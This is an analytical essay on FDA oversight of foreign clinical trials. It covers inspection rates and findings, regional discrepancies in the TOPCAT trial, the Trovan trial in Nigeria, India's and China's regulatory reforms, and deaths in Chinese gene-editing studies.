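The control group was also an issue when Eli Lilly and its Chinese partner Innovent asked the FDA to approve sintilimab, an immunotherapy for lung cancer. According to AgencyIQ's *External groups seek to chart course for global oncology trials*, the supporting trial ran in 48 hospitals, all in China. It compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with a placebo plus chemotherapy, but American doctors were by then routinely adding a similar immunotherapy drug to the chemotherapy. In February 2022 the FDA's outside cancer advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run further trials to show that the results applied to US patients and care. In March Lilly reported that the FDA had declined to approve the drug and recommended a trial in several regions comparing it with the standard treatment.

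The FDA's demand would have given the new trial's control group better care, but only incidentally. Its purpose was to make the evidence useful to American doctors. The same reasoning would not improve care for participants in a trial of a disease for which American treatment is no better than local treatment.

An application that relies on Chinese data can still succeed. The FDA approved penpulimab, another immunotherapy, in April 2025 after inspecting investigators in China, including three for a Phase 2 trial that took place entirely there, according to Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data*. The drug treats a cancer of the upper throat that is rare in the United States and far more common in southern China, which gave the agency less reason to insist on American patients. Draft guidance from 2024 asks companies to show that foreign cancer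 trial results apply to US patients and medical care, but the FDA applies it flexibly. In 2025 it declined to approve wider use of the lymphoma drug glofitamab after finding that the results seemed to depend mainly on Asian patients. It did approve the myeloma drug belantamab mafodotin, although fewer than 5% of the patients in the drug's main trials came from the United States.

### Trials the FDA learns about late or never

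The regulation applies only when a company wants to use its results in the United States. A firm that plans to sell a drug only in China is subject to Chinese law and to the rules of any other market it later hopes to enter. The FDA also has no power over a hospital doctor abroad who starts a trial without planning to seek US approval.

First-in-human trials are the hardest case, even when the company wants US approval. Bollyky notes that if the company runs such a trial in China without an IND, the FDA learns about it only if and when the company submits the data. By then it is too late to prevent an injury or a failure of consent. If the drug does badly and the company abandons it, the FDA may never hear of the trial. The agency therefore tends to see early trials of drugs that looked promising, and these trials are a poor sample for judging how safely companies treat the first people to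 take a drug.

Refusing the data is also a weaker penalty for a Phase 1 trial. A company whose Phase 3 trial does not count may lose its approval, along with years of work and a large investment. A Phase 1 trial is small and much cheaper to repeat, and the company keeps what it learned from the first one, such as which compound reaches its target and at what dose. It can use that knowledge to raise money or sell the rights to the drug.

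### Washington's response in 2026

On 22 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent, announced Operation TrialBlazer to bring early trials back to the United States. Its main project is a faster IND. In the version the FDA put out for comment in June, university hospitals and CROs would help companies prepare their applications and advise on toxicology, manufacturing and the trial plan. Companies could submit an application in stages, and the FDA could still halt a trial. The FDA (2026) announced the final design on 15 September and began taking applications. It has also proposed halving the application fee, from October 2027, for drugs with a Phase 1 trial in the United States.

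Bollyky sees useful elements in the plan but says it does not fully address the FDA's shortage of reviewers. In July the agency's drug centre still had 18% fewer staff than at the start of the 2025 fiscal year. The plan also raises a safety concern because CROs depend on drug companies for their income, and the environmental auditors in Gujarat reported false figures under a similar arrangement. The FDA's own review should limit this danger, as long as the understaffed agency does not rely too heavily on the outside advice.

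The agency took a harder line on trials that stay abroad. In FDA's *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026), published on 2 September, four senior officials warned companies that the agency may refuse data from sites it cannot inspect. The FDA already had this power, but the officials also promised more foreign inspections, including of Phase 1 trials, and more public information about sites that deny or restrict access. Goodwin notes that some sites ask inspectors to sign agreements that the FDA cannot accept, such as statements on political questions. According to IANS's *US House panel seeks curbs on Chinese drug-trial data* (2026), for example, the House Select Committee on China alleged in November that an investigator at a military hospital in Beijing obstructed access in 2021 and 2024 by requiring inspectors to recognise China's claims over Taiwan.

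Members of Congress want to go further. On 29 April the House Appropriations Committee advanced the FDA's 2027 funding bill with a report that sought to bar the agency from considering clinical data from sites in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in support of applications to test new drugs in people (INDs). Hogan Lovells' *House committee report signals limits on foreign clinical data* explains that the language appears in the report, not the bill, so it would not have the force of law even if Congress passed the bill. It also does not cover applications for marketing approval. In August, after deaths in Chinese gene therapy trials, two House members asked the FDA to refuse Chinese data unless the agency had recently audited the site. The Select Committee's proposals of 23 November, which are also only recommendations, include a ban on results from Chinese military hospitals and from Xinjiang,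 where China has detained Uyghurs on a large scale.

### Refusing a country or refusing a site

The main objection to banning a whole country's data is that the FDA would lose its influence over how trials there are run. A Chinese hospital that wants American sponsors has a reason to follow GCP and keep its records in order, because those sponsors can't use the data if it doesn't. If the FDA refused all Chinese data, even careful hospitals would lose that reason. Companies could still use China to find out which compounds work and then repeat the first official trial in Australia. People in the Chinese trials would have only local law and the requirements of other markets to protect them.

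A ban could also hide evidence of harm, such as an injury in a Chinese trial, that American reviewers need before a drug reaches volunteers at home. Current rules require companies filing an IND to report earlier human experience with the drug, including bad results from trials that the FDA would not count in the drug's favour. The April language would stop the agency from "accepting, reviewing, or considering" the covered data in support of an application, and it leaves unclear how this fits with the duty to report.

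Supporters of tighter limits reply that a standard means little if nobody can check it. The FDA rarely inspects trial sites in China, so a company running trials there has less to fear from breaking the rules. Accepting its data could even make matters worse, since the company would get the benefit of meeting GCP without having met it. Bollyky draws a milder conclusion, that the best chance of more FDA oversight is to hold more first-in-human trials in the United States.

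The reply is strongest against individual sites that refuse access, and the FDA can already reject their data without a ban. Rejecting data site by site also preserves other hospitals' incentive to admit inspectors, because those that do keep their foreign business. Some companies have begun to be similarly selective. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee Investigation* (2026) reports that five large US drug companies have ruled out future trials in Xinjiang and at Chinese military hospitals.

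This approach has limits where the government, rather than the hospital, decides whether inspectors may enter. It also works badly where participants may not be free to refuse. An inspector can confirm that a patient in Xinjiang signed a consent form, but not that the patient felt able to say no, so the case for excluding that region is stronger than the case for excluding all of China. At sites that do admit inspectors, the obstacles are mostly money and staff. Bollyky proposes that companies pay a fee to fund inspections when they submit foreign data with an IND, and points out that a similar fee for foreign drug factories helped the FDA find breaches of manufacturing standards.

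## What inspections and data checks have found at foreign trial sites

The FDA can refuse data from a foreign trial that broke its rules, but first it has to find out what happened there, mainly by sending an inspector to the hospital to check the company's results against the staff's own records. The agency inspects few sites, especially abroad, and the foreign sites it does inspect get slightly better ratings than American ones. Good records may be weaker evidence than they seem, because blood tests in the TOPCAT heart failure trial contradicted the sites' pill records.

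### How many sites get a visit

*Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog at the FDA's parent department, covers drugs and biological products that the FDA approved in fiscal 2008. Most of the applications for these products used foreign data, and 54% of all trial sites were abroad. The FDA inspected 102 of 5,459 American sites (1.9%) and 45 of 6,485 foreign ones (0.7%). It inspected no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved, including Peru, which had the fourth-highest enrollment of any country (13,628 people).

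Inspectors generally had one week for a foreign visit, including travel, and could not easily stay longer if they found a problem. They also needed visas and translators. The FDA budgeted about $40,000 for an inspection wherever it took place, so money was less of an obstacle. By 2026, however, FDA leaders were describing foreign sites as more expensive to inspect, according to Applied Clinical Trials.

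The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later counted the FDA's clinical research inspections from October 2011 to March 2023. GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) reports that 28% were abroad. In a subset of mostly recent applications, about two thirds of the clinical investigators, the doctors who run a trial at each site, worked abroad. In 2008, foreign sites made up 54% of all sites and received 31% of inspections, so the share of inspections abroad did not rise with the share of research. On these figures, an American investigator was roughly five times as likely as a foreign one to be inspected, compared with 2.7 times in 2008. The newer ratio is approximate because the FDA keeps no full list of trial sites and the two figures behind it cover different sets of research.

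FDA officials told GAO that they prefer American sites partly because these show how a drug performs alongside American care. This preference makes sense for judging whether the drug works for Americans, but it gives participants elsewhere less protection.

According to GAO, total visits also fell, from 976 in fiscal 2017 to 477 in 2021, because of the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. The 306 visits in the first five months of fiscal 2023 suggest a partial recovery. The FDA then had about 100 inspectors for this work, while one of its incomplete databases listed more than 350,000 clinical investigators. In 2026 a senior FDA representative said the agency had added inspectors at its China office and elsewhere, according to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*.

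Other regulators fill some of the gap. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have worked together on inspections since September 2009 (Sellers, Mihaescu and colleagues, 2022, *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings*). In 2022 the FDA received 20 documents from foreign regulators about 11 applications. It can use such information in its review but cannot count another country's inspection as its own, because the legal requirements differ.

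### What the inspectors found

*A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025), written by three FDA officials, is the fullest comparison of inspection results in the US and abroad. It covers 2,836 routine inspections that the agency made between 2017 and 2023 to support decisions on marketing applications. About 86% were of clinical investigators, and the rest were mostly of drug companies and CROs.

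Each inspection ends with one of three ratings. "No action indicated" means the inspector found no problems, or only insignificant ones. "Voluntary action indicated" means the FDA found problems but leaves the site to correct them. "Official action indicated" means the FDA found violations serious enough to act on, for example by sending a warning letter.

| Final rating | Foreign establishments (827) | US establishments (2,009) |
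|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | 699 (84.5%) | 1,603 (79.8%) |
| Voluntary action indicated | 124 (15.0%) | 401 (19.9%) |
| Official action indicated | 4 (0.5%) | 5 (0.2%) |

Foreign establishments did better on the first line and worse on the last. The first gap is probably not due to chance, which would produce one that large only about three times in a thousand. The gap in serious ratings is based on nine inspections in seven years. If location made no difference, at least four of the nine would still be abroad about one time in four.

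These figures are evidence against the idea that foreign sites are generally careless, but they can't establish that foreign sites are as good as American ones. The FDA normally announces routine visits in advance both in the United States and abroad, so the notice affects the comparison only if foreign sites get more of it or use it differently. Foreign visits were also short when the Inspector General studied them, and inspectors with less time tend to find less.

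The choice of sites is a bigger problem for comparing foreign and American inspection results. FDA reviewers usually pick three to five investigators from the dozens or hundreds in an application, using a tool that scores 23 risk factors, including enrolment and serious side effects. In 2008 the main reason for choosing a site was high enrolment. If the FDA visits ordinary American sites but only the largest foreign ones, the two groups differ in size as well as location. Large sites may have better staff, or they may have enrolled patients too fast, so we don't know which way this biases the comparison.

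McGuire and colleagues also left out some of the worst cases. They excluded inspections that a site refused and inspections prompted by complaints, the type that produces most of the serious ratings. They also excluded studies that test whether a generic drug reaches the blood as the original does. Half of the FDA's inspections of such studies took place abroad, often in India, which had 730 inspections of all kinds, far more than any other foreign country. When GAO reported in 2024, FDA rules for most generic studies did not specifically require staff to follow the study plan or keep study records, so an inspector could see bad practice and have no violation to cite.

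FDA reviewers can also lower a rating after the visit. Inspectors recommended the most serious rating after 26 inspections, and reviewers lowered it in 18 of those cases. Inspectors had recommended that rating for 1.2% of foreign establishments and 0.8% of American ones. In a wider set of inspections from fiscal 2012 to 2020, reviewers lowered nearly 60% of such recommendations. GAO interviewed 15 inspectors, and six felt that some sites were escaping responsibility. FDA officials replied that sites often send missing documents later, and that a rating depends on the exact wording of the trial's plan.

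The officials also pointed out that reviewers can discard a site's data whatever its rating. In a preliminary FDA analysis, reviewers recommended a step such as excluding data or asking for more information for 21% of the new-drug applications that had inspections. That suggests inspections turn up doubtful data much more often than the serious ratings imply. A separate figure for foreign sites would be a better test of them than the ratings are, but the analysis doesn't give one.

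CROs did best, with no action indicated at 112 of 122. McGuire and colleagues do not say how many of the 122 were outside the US, so this result offers little reassurance about contracting research out abroad. Bollyky told Congress it was unclear whether the FDA had inspected any CROs or ethics committees in other countries.

### Tracing the 93% figure

Bollyky's testimony of July 2026 also contains a much starker comparison, with 93% of the FDA's inspections between January 2016 and July 2023 in the United States and only 20 of 2,732 in China. Its footnote cites McGuire and colleagues as the source, but their paper reports 2,836 inspections, 70.8% of them in the United States, and gives no separate figure for China.

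The numbers match a different paper, which the testimony cites in its next footnote for another purpose. In *Unveiling quality of clinical trial in China*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched the FDA's public database for inspections in the United States, Europe, Japan and China only. The 93% is the American share of inspections in those four places. Because it excludes countries such as India and Canada and all of Latin America, it overstates the American share of all FDA inspections.

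Other counts support the figure of 20 inspections for China. Huang and colleagues found 45 inspections there from 2009 to July 2023, and GAO counted 46 between October 2011 and March 2023 using a somewhat different definition. By either count, the FDA made about three or four inspections a year in China, where close to a third of the world's new trials were starting by 2024.

In China, the share of FDA inspections rated "no action indicated" rose from 12 of 25 in 2009–2015 to 17 of 20 afterwards, and the number of serious ratings fell from two to none. Huang and colleagues take this as confirmation that trial quality has risen since China tightened its rules, including a 2015 order that companies check their own data. One of them is an official of China's drug regulator, which has a stake in the answer, but the FDA assigned the ratings.

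Twenty visits are weak evidence. With 17 clean results out of 20, the true share of clean sites could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Even if one Chinese site in seven deserved a serious rating, 20 visits would produce no such ratings about 5% of the time. The FDA also chose these sites from trials whose sponsors were seeking American approval, and those sponsors have the most reason to pick careful hospitals. The ratings are even weaker evidence about trials that Chinese doctors run for themselves.

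### TOPCAT and the missing metabolite

In the TOPCAT trial as a whole, the combined rate of cardiovascular deaths, non-fatal cardiac arrests and hospital stays for heart failure was 11% lower among patients on spironolactone, but chance could explain the difference (hazard ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.04). A hazard ratio below 1 favours the drug, and a confidence interval that includes 1 means the result is consistent with no effect.

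The two regions gave different answers. The hazard ratio was 0.82 in the Americas (0.69 to 0.98) and 1.10 in Russia and Georgia (0.79 to 1.51). Inverse-variance pooling shows how these become a single unconvincing result. It averages the logarithms of the hazard ratios and gives each region a weight of 1 divided by its squared standard error, so the more precise estimate counts for more. The standard error comes from the confidence interval:

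standard error = (ln upper limit − ln lower limit) ÷ 3.92

| | Hazard ratio | Logarithm | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 0.82 | −0.198 | 0.090 | 124.8 (77%) |
| Russia and Georgia | 1.10 | 0.095 | 0.165 | 36.6 (23%) |
| Pooled | 0.88 | −0.132 | 0.079 | 161.4 |

The pooled log hazard ratio is (124.8 × −0.198 + 36.6 × 0.095) ÷ 161.4, or about −0.132. This gives a hazard ratio of 0.88, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.02, which is very close to the published 0.89.

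Russia and Georgia had 49% of the patients but only 23% of the weight in the pooled result, because weight depends on the number of events and their patients had few. That was still enough to push the upper limit of the pooled confidence interval above 1. If the drug had appeared to work as well there as in the Americas, and the precision of the Russia and Georgia estimate had stayed the same, the pooled interval would have been 0.70 to 0.96 and the trial would have been positive.

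The blood tests by de Denus, O'Meara and colleagues suggest one reason it did not. They found no canrenone, the drug's breakdown product, in 30% of the Russians who reported taking spironolactone, against 3% of the North Americans. MDedge's *More TOPCAT flaws back spironolactone's HFpEF efficacy*, a conference report on this type of heart failure, adds that canrenone rose with the reported dose in the American patients but not in the Russian patients. Even Russians with some canrenone in their blood may therefore not have been taking the dose in their records. O'Meara concluded that patients in Russia, and "probably" in Georgia too, took less of the drug than reported.

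Side effects support the same conclusion. Spironolactone raises potassium in the blood, and across the trial 18.7% of patients on the drug had high potassium, against 9.1% on placebo. *Regional Variation in TOPCAT* (Pfeffer, 2015) found this effect in the Americas but no significant one in Russia and Georgia. Potassium is measured by a routine laboratory test, so staff could not easily raise it by wrongly recording that a patient took the pills.

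Missed pills can't explain the whole gap, though. If 30% of the patients assigned to the drug took none and the rest got the full American benefit, the hazard ratio would be about 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.87, which is well below 1.10. Lower use of the drug at untested sites could explain more of the gap. So could patients who did not have the disease, since the drug can't prevent heart failure events in people who were unlikely to have any. Chance may explain the rest, because the confidence interval for Russia and Georgia includes 0.87.

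A less troubling explanation for the low event rates in Russia and Georgia is that doctors in different countries may diagnose heart failure differently or admit patients more or less readily. *International geographic variation in event rates* examined two earlier trials in the same type of heart failure. After adjustment for differences between patients, hospital stays for heart failure were more frequent in the United States and Canada than in Eastern Europe and Russia, by 34% in I-Preserve and 85% in CHARM-Preserved, while death rates differed little. But Pfeffer put the gap in TOPCAT at about fourfold. The comparison with the earlier trials is loose, because the TOPCAT figures were unadjusted and also counted deaths and cardiac arrests. Still, ordinary differences in medical practice seem unlikely to account for the whole gap.

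Some cardiologists now rely on the result from the Americas, and Pfeffer told MDedge that the blood tests supported its reliability. Critics object that if researchers may drop a region after seeing the results, they could make many failed drugs appear to work. The objection is strong here because the difference between the regional effects was not statistically significant and the American confidence interval only just excludes 1. In TOPCAT's favour, the safety board had noticed the low event rates while the trial was still running, and the result of a canrenone test does not depend on whether the drug helped.

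I would therefore treat the Russian and Georgian data as unreliable, but I would not give the American figure as much weight as a successful trial planned for the Americas alone. *Nonsteroidal Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists in Heart Failure*, a 2026 review, is similarly cautious, and adds that the benefit seemed larger in patients with more natriuretic peptide, a blood marker of heart failure. That would fit a trial in which many patients had little heart failure to treat.

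### Treatment effects in richer and poorer countries

Researchers can also look for problems abroad by comparing trial results across many treatments. Panagiotou, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and Ioannidis (2013), in *Comparative effect sizes in randomised trials from less developed and more developed countries*, collected 139 meta-analyses of deaths, each combining trials from both kinds of country. Only five showed a statistically significant difference between the two groups, but taken together, the treatments looked about 12% better in the less developed countries (relative odds ratio 1.12, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.18).

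Crude error is an unlikely cause because deaths are hard to misrecord. Poorer ordinary care or selective publication could explain the pattern. *Do Certain Countries Produce Only Positive Results?* (Vickers and colleagues, 1998) found that 99% of the Chinese trials in its sample favoured the treatment being tested, compared with 75% of the English ones. Honest trials would not succeed 99% of the time, so either the failures went unpublished or the trials were badly biased.

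Neither study is a good measure of how carefully sites followed the rules, because different problems can push the results in opposite directions. Unpublished failed trials and weak blinding make a treatment look better than it is. Missed pills and enrolling patients without the disease make it look worse, as they probably did in TOPCAT. A country could have many problems of both kinds and still have a normal average result.

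Unusual results can also come from American sites. The PLATO trial (2009) compared the anti-clotting drug ticagrelor with an older drug in 43 countries. Ticagrelor did better overall (hazard ratio 0.84) but seemed to do worse in the United States (1.27, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.75). The difference may be due to chance or to the much higher doses of aspirin that American doctors gave. The FDA approved ticagrelor with a warning against combining it with more than 100 milligrams of aspirin a day. If Russia had been the exception, many readers would have suspected the Russian sites first.

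### Records and physical evidence

Inspectors who visit a hospital mostly compare documents with one another. This works well for finding failures that leave a gap in the file, such as missing consent, which a blood test would not detect. In one case that GAO describes, an investigator had enrolled ineligible patients, failed to report side effects and begun screening people before they consented.

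Checking a site's records against the submitted data is much less effective when staff have written down something that didn't happen, because the records then agree with each other. At TOPCAT's Russian and Georgian sites, the adherence records looked better than the American ones, and an inspector could have found that they matched the submitted data perfectly. The problem is worse with remote checks. Inspectors told GAO that the delay between requesting documents and receiving them gives a site time to edit them or create new ones.

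Inspectors can detect fraud more easily when the file contains raw measurements. In 2014 French inspectors visited GVK Biosciences, a contract research organization in Hyderabad that ran generic drug studies, and found that staff had manipulated heart tracings over at least five years. The tracings exposed the fraud because a heartbeat is harder to fake convincingly than a tick in a box. In January 2015 the European Medicines Agency recommended that countries suspend about 700 medicines approved based on the company's studies, although it had no evidence that any of them had harmed patients.

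Laboratories in other countries can also test stored blood to check whether patients had the disease, took the drug and responded to it. This requires no visa and no cooperation from the hospital at the time of testing, so it is useful for places that inspectors can't reach, such as Russia since 2022. But the check is only as independent as the people who handle the samples. In 2016 the FDA reported that staff at Semler Research, a CRO in Bangalore, had substituted and manipulated participants' blood samples.

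Sponsors could build such tests into a trial from the start, with a central laboratory confirming each diagnosis and checking drug levels in a random sample of patients at every site. If the results came back while the trial was running, the sponsor could retrain or drop a bad site before it spoiled the data. TOPCAT's canrenone results came years after the trial ended. These tests protect the data better than they protect participants. To check consent, the FDA still relies on signatures and on local ethics committees, which it seldom inspects.

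## What host countries did after the trials arrived

Those local committees work under the host country's law, so participants' safety depends partly on what the host government does once foreign trials arrive. The government can relax its rules to attract more trials, leave its rules unchanged, or tighten them after something goes wrong. Nigeria, India and China all have stricter written rules than they had in the 1990s, but the rules often came years after people had been harmed. China still lets some of the riskiest early trials bypass its drug regulator.

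### Nigeria and the Trovan trial

In the first half of 1996 Nigeria recorded about 110,000 cases of meningitis and 11,700 deaths. In April a Pfizer team went to the Infectious Diseases Hospital in Kano to test Trovan (trovafloxacin), an antibiotic that no country had yet approved. The team gave 100 children Trovan, mostly by mouth, and 100 others ceftriaxone, a standard injected treatment. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières was treating patients at the same hospital with another proven drug.

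Five children died on Trovan and six on ceftriaxone, the standard drug. Both death rates were about half the epidemic's national rate of 10.7%, and Pfizer argued that the trial had saved lives. That comparison is weak because the national rate includes patients who got care late or not at all. The trial was also too small to show that Trovan worked as well as ceftriaxone. Trovan's true death rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7 percentage points lower than ceftriaxone's to 5 points higher. The families' lawyers alleged that Pfizer had lowered the ceftriaxone dose, which would have made Trovan look better by comparison, while Pfizer maintained that the dose was adequate. Some survivors were left deaf, paralysed or brain-damaged, but meningitis can also cause these injuries, so nobody could show which ones came from the treatment.

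Pfizer had no signed consent forms. It said that nurses had explained the trial in Hausa and that parents had agreed orally. Families said nobody had told them the drug was experimental or that they could have the charity's treatment instead.

The evidence of ethics review was worse. Pfizer held a letter dated 28 March 1996 in which a Kano teaching hospital's ethics committee approved the trial, but the hospital had no ethics committee at the time. The Nigerian doctor who led the trial locally told the *Washington Post* in 2001 that his office had written the letter afterwards and backdated it. The requirement for proof of ethics review had led to a letter without any review. Pfizer dropped its application to sell Trovan for epidemic meningitis after FDA reviewers questioned the data, so American market rules limited the use of the results but did nothing for the children in the trial.

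Nigeria's government acted on Pfizer's 1996 trial only after the *Washington Post* published its first investigation in December 2000. An official panel concluded in 2001 that the trial was illegal, but the government never released the report, and the newspaper obtained a copy in 2006. Families sued Pfizer in New York in 2001. In 2009 a federal appeals court let the case proceed, holding that international law forbids medical experiments on people without their consent. Kano State sued Pfizer in 2007 and settled in 2009 for $75 million, of which up to $35 million was for participants. Pfizer admitted no wrongdoing. The first four families received $175,000 each in August 2011.

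Nigeria set up a working National Health Research Ethics Committee in the mid-2000s and adopted a national code in 2007. The code requires a registered ethics committee to approve any health research on people before it starts. A 2014 law gave the national committee a statutory basis. Besides the scandal, the rapid growth of American-funded HIV research was probably a cause, because that research needed local committees that could satisfy US grant rules. The national committee's first chairman, Clement Adebamowo, also ran a bioethics training programme in Ibadan that NIH paid for.

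The Trovan trial may have harmed people who took no part in it. In 2003 and 2004 Kano suspended polio vaccination for almost a year over rumours that the vaccine was unsafe, and polio spread from northern Nigeria to other countries. People in Kano cited the trial as a reason not to trust foreign medicine, but religious and political disputes also contributed to the boycott, so the extent of the trial's role is uncertain.

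### India loosens its rules, then tightens them

Before 2005 a foreign company testing a new drug could run each trial phase in India only after that phase was complete elsewhere. In January 2005 the government amended its rules to drop this delay for Phase 2 and Phase 3, so Indian hospitals could join worldwide trials from the start. The amendment also set out the requirements for ethics review, consent and the international Good Clinical Practice (GCP) standard in more detail. But India had few people to enforce these requirements, and its ethics committees did not have to register with the regulator. By 2010 the regulator was approving about 500 trials a year.

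Public anger first centred on a study that its organiser, the American non-profit PATH, described as a demonstration project rather than a clinical trial. In 2009 PATH began giving vaccines against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, to about 23,000 girls in Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat. India had already licensed the vaccines. Seven girls died, and the government suspended the project in April 2010, before anyone had established the causes. A government inquiry later found that the vaccine was very unlikely to have caused the deaths, which included a drowning and a snake bite, but it also found serious failures of consent. Hostel wardens had signed 2,763 of the 9,543 consent forms from Andhra Pradesh in place of parents.

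Deaths in ordinary drug trials had drawn attention too. The health ministry told the Supreme Court that 57,303 people had enrolled in 475 trials of new drugs between January 2005 and June 2012, and that 2,644 of them had died. Many of these patients had cancer or heart disease and would have died anyway, though newspapers often quoted the full number as the toll of drug testing. The ministry attributed 80 of the deaths (3%) to the trials, but that figure may be too low, because the judgement on each death came largely from the doctors and companies running the trial. Only 17 of the drugs had reached the Indian market.

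The case came from Swasthya Adhikar Manch, a health rights group in Indore. In January 2013 the court ordered that no trial of a new drug could go ahead without the personal supervision of the country's top health official. Within weeks the government required ethics committees to register and sponsors to treat and compensate injured participants. Officials later set the payment for a death with a formula:

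compensation = (B × F × R) ÷ 99.37

B is a base of 800,000 rupees. F depends on age and falls from 228.54 for participants aged 16 or under to 99.37 for those over 65. R depends on how ill the person was when they joined the trial, and ranges from 0.5 for someone with only months to live to 4 for a healthy volunteer. The family of a dying 70-year-old would receive 400,000 rupees (roughly $6,500 at the time), and the family of a healthy 16-year-old about 7.4 million (roughly $120,000). A fixed formula spares poor families a long lawsuit like the one in Kano. It also charges sponsors most for the deaths of healthy people, who have the most to lose.

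Researchers objected mainly to another part of India's 2013 rules, which required sponsors to compensate participants harmed because the test drug did not work or because they received a placebo. Trials test whether a drug works, so this came close to charging sponsors for running them. NIH stopped about 40 trials in India. In late 2013 the Supreme Court held up 162 trials that the regulator had already approved, letting only five proceed at first. Investigators also had to start recording consent on video.

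| Year | Trials approved by India's regulator (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 500 |
| 2011 | 325 |
| 2012 | 262 |
| 2013 | 107 |

About 60% of the fall came before the 2013 rules, although industry groups blamed those rules for the collapse. The regulator had already slowed down under criticism from Parliament and the press, and companies could see new rules coming. As with American stem cell research in 2001, uncertainty seems to have driven work away before any restriction took effect. The 2013 rules and the court's orders probably account for much of the final decline.

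India then removed the parts that sponsors found hardest to accept and kept most of the rest. From December 2014, companies owed compensation for an ineffective drug or a placebo only if they had withheld available standard care. From 2015, investigators had to film consent only for vulnerable participants in trials of new drugs. The New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules of 2019 kept compensation and registered ethics committees but gave the regulator 90 working days to decide on most trials. For a drug discovered in India, the regulator has 30 working days, and the trial is treated as approved if it doesn't respond in that time.

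These reforms helped participants more than they improved the reliability of data. French and American inspectors, not Indian ones, exposed the frauds at GVK Biosciences and Semler Research.

### China's audit and its faster approvals

China tightened its rules on data before the number of trials rose sharply. By 2015 its drug regulator had a backlog of about 22,000 applications, many of them for cheap copies of existing drugs supported by poor evidence. On 22 July that year it told companies with 1,622 pending applications to check their own clinical trial data within about a month. They could withdraw an application without penalty, but if inspectors later found false data, the regulator would publish the names of those responsible and bar further applications.

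The regulator later extended the order to new applications, bringing the total to 2,033 by mid-2017. Companies had withdrawn 1,316 of them, or 65%. Another 258 needed no check, mostly because they did not depend on a trial. Excluding those, the withdrawal rate was about 74%. Inspectors had examined the trials behind 313 applications and suspected fabrication in 38, or 12%.

Some news reports in 2016 misread the early withdrawals as showing that 80% of Chinese trial data was fake. Withdrawal doesn't prove fraud, since a company might have lost its records or decided that a low-priced generic was not worth defending. The 12% figure is also a poor estimate, and probably too low, because companies with the worst data had the strongest reason to withdraw before an inspection. Even so, companies withdrew most of the applications that depended on trials after the regulator announced it would check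 them.

In June 2017 China's drug regulator joined the ICH, the body that sets GCP, which committed China to adopting its guidelines. A revised national version of GCP took effect in July 2020. Approval to start a trial had often taken more than a year, but since July 2018 a company has been able to start if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. China also hired hundreds of reviewers, so the faster decisions did not come only from less scrutiny. Companies registered 2,602 drug trials on the regulator's platform in 2020 and about 4,900 in 2024.

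In February 2023, four government bodies extended formal ethics review from hospitals to universities and research institutes and repeated that participants must not pay to take part in research. Rules that took effect that December require a second, outside review of high-risk work. Separate rules for investigator-initiated trials, which are started by a hospital's own doctors rather than by a drug company, took effect in October 2024.

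### Trials that skip the national regulator

Investigator-initiated trials are the main exception to the national reforms. A company that wants approval for a drug needs the drug regulator's permission to test it, but a doctor at a major hospital can test a new cell or gene therapy with the approval of the hospital's own scientific and ethics committees. Companies often supply the therapy and use the results to decide whether to run a formal trial.

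The route has produced good medicine. Doctors in Xi'an used it to first test a cell therapy from the Chinese company Legend for the blood cancer myeloma, and in 2017 they reported remissions in 33 of 35 patients. That year Johnson & Johnson paid $350 million upfront for a share of the rights. The FDA approved the treatment, Carvykti, in 2022, after a formal trial in the United States that had to meet its usual standard. But Johnson & Johnson had already paid on the basis of the earlier results, which shows that foreign buyers can reward the lighter route as well as the stricter one.

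*Three deaths in China shake trust* (Cross, August 2026) reported that three people had died in investigator-initiated trials in China, two after gene editing and one in a trial for autoimmune disease. The two gene-editing deaths are much better documented than the third.

The first was a six-year-old girl with Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare condition that slows a child's development but is not usually fatal. Zilong Qiu, a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine, had designed a treatment to correct the single wrong letter in her DNA, using viruses to carry the editing tool through her spinal fluid to her brain. She received the treatment at Xinhua Hospital on 24 March 2025 and died a week later of an immune reaction that damaged her small blood vessels. *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (Borrell, 2026), a joint investigation by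 *Science* and the watchdog site Retraction Watch, made her death public on 23 July 2026.

Shanghai's government then held its own inquiry. 央视新闻's *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026), from China's state broadcaster, gives the full text of the findings. The hospital's ethics committee had found the safety evidence inadequate and asked for more, but it approved the trial on 2 January 2025 without receiving it. The final report on tests in monkeys was ready in February, before the girl's treatment, but Qiu's team did not promptly pass the results to the doctor in charge of the trial. All four monkeys had moderate to severe liver damage, according to Palmgren's *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death* (2026). The consent form listed serious complications but did not give the risk of death enough prominence.

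The family had also paid for much of the work. The inquiry found that they had given 5.3 million yuan in what it classed as donations, mostly for making the viruses and testing on animals, and gifts worth another 1.06 million yuan to members of the research team. One researcher, who was also on the hospital's staff, had taken 900,000 yuan. So some of the people judging whether the treatment was ready had taken money from parents desperate for it to go ahead.

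The ethics committee approved the study three months after the new rules on investigator-initiated trials took effect. The hospital held the required reviews, but its reviewers did not insist on the evidence they had asked for. The paperwork existed, as it had in Kano, but in Shanghai a real committee had met and identified the problem.

A rough comparison is the case of a baby known as KJ, whose doctors in Philadelphia gave him a custom base-editing treatment a month before the girl received hers. The FDA reviewed the plan within about a week and allowed it, so national review need not cause a long delay for a single patient. KJ recovered well enough to go home. His better outcome is weak evidence about the two systems, because he had a life-threatening liver disease and his doctors delivered the treatment with fatty particles instead of viruses.

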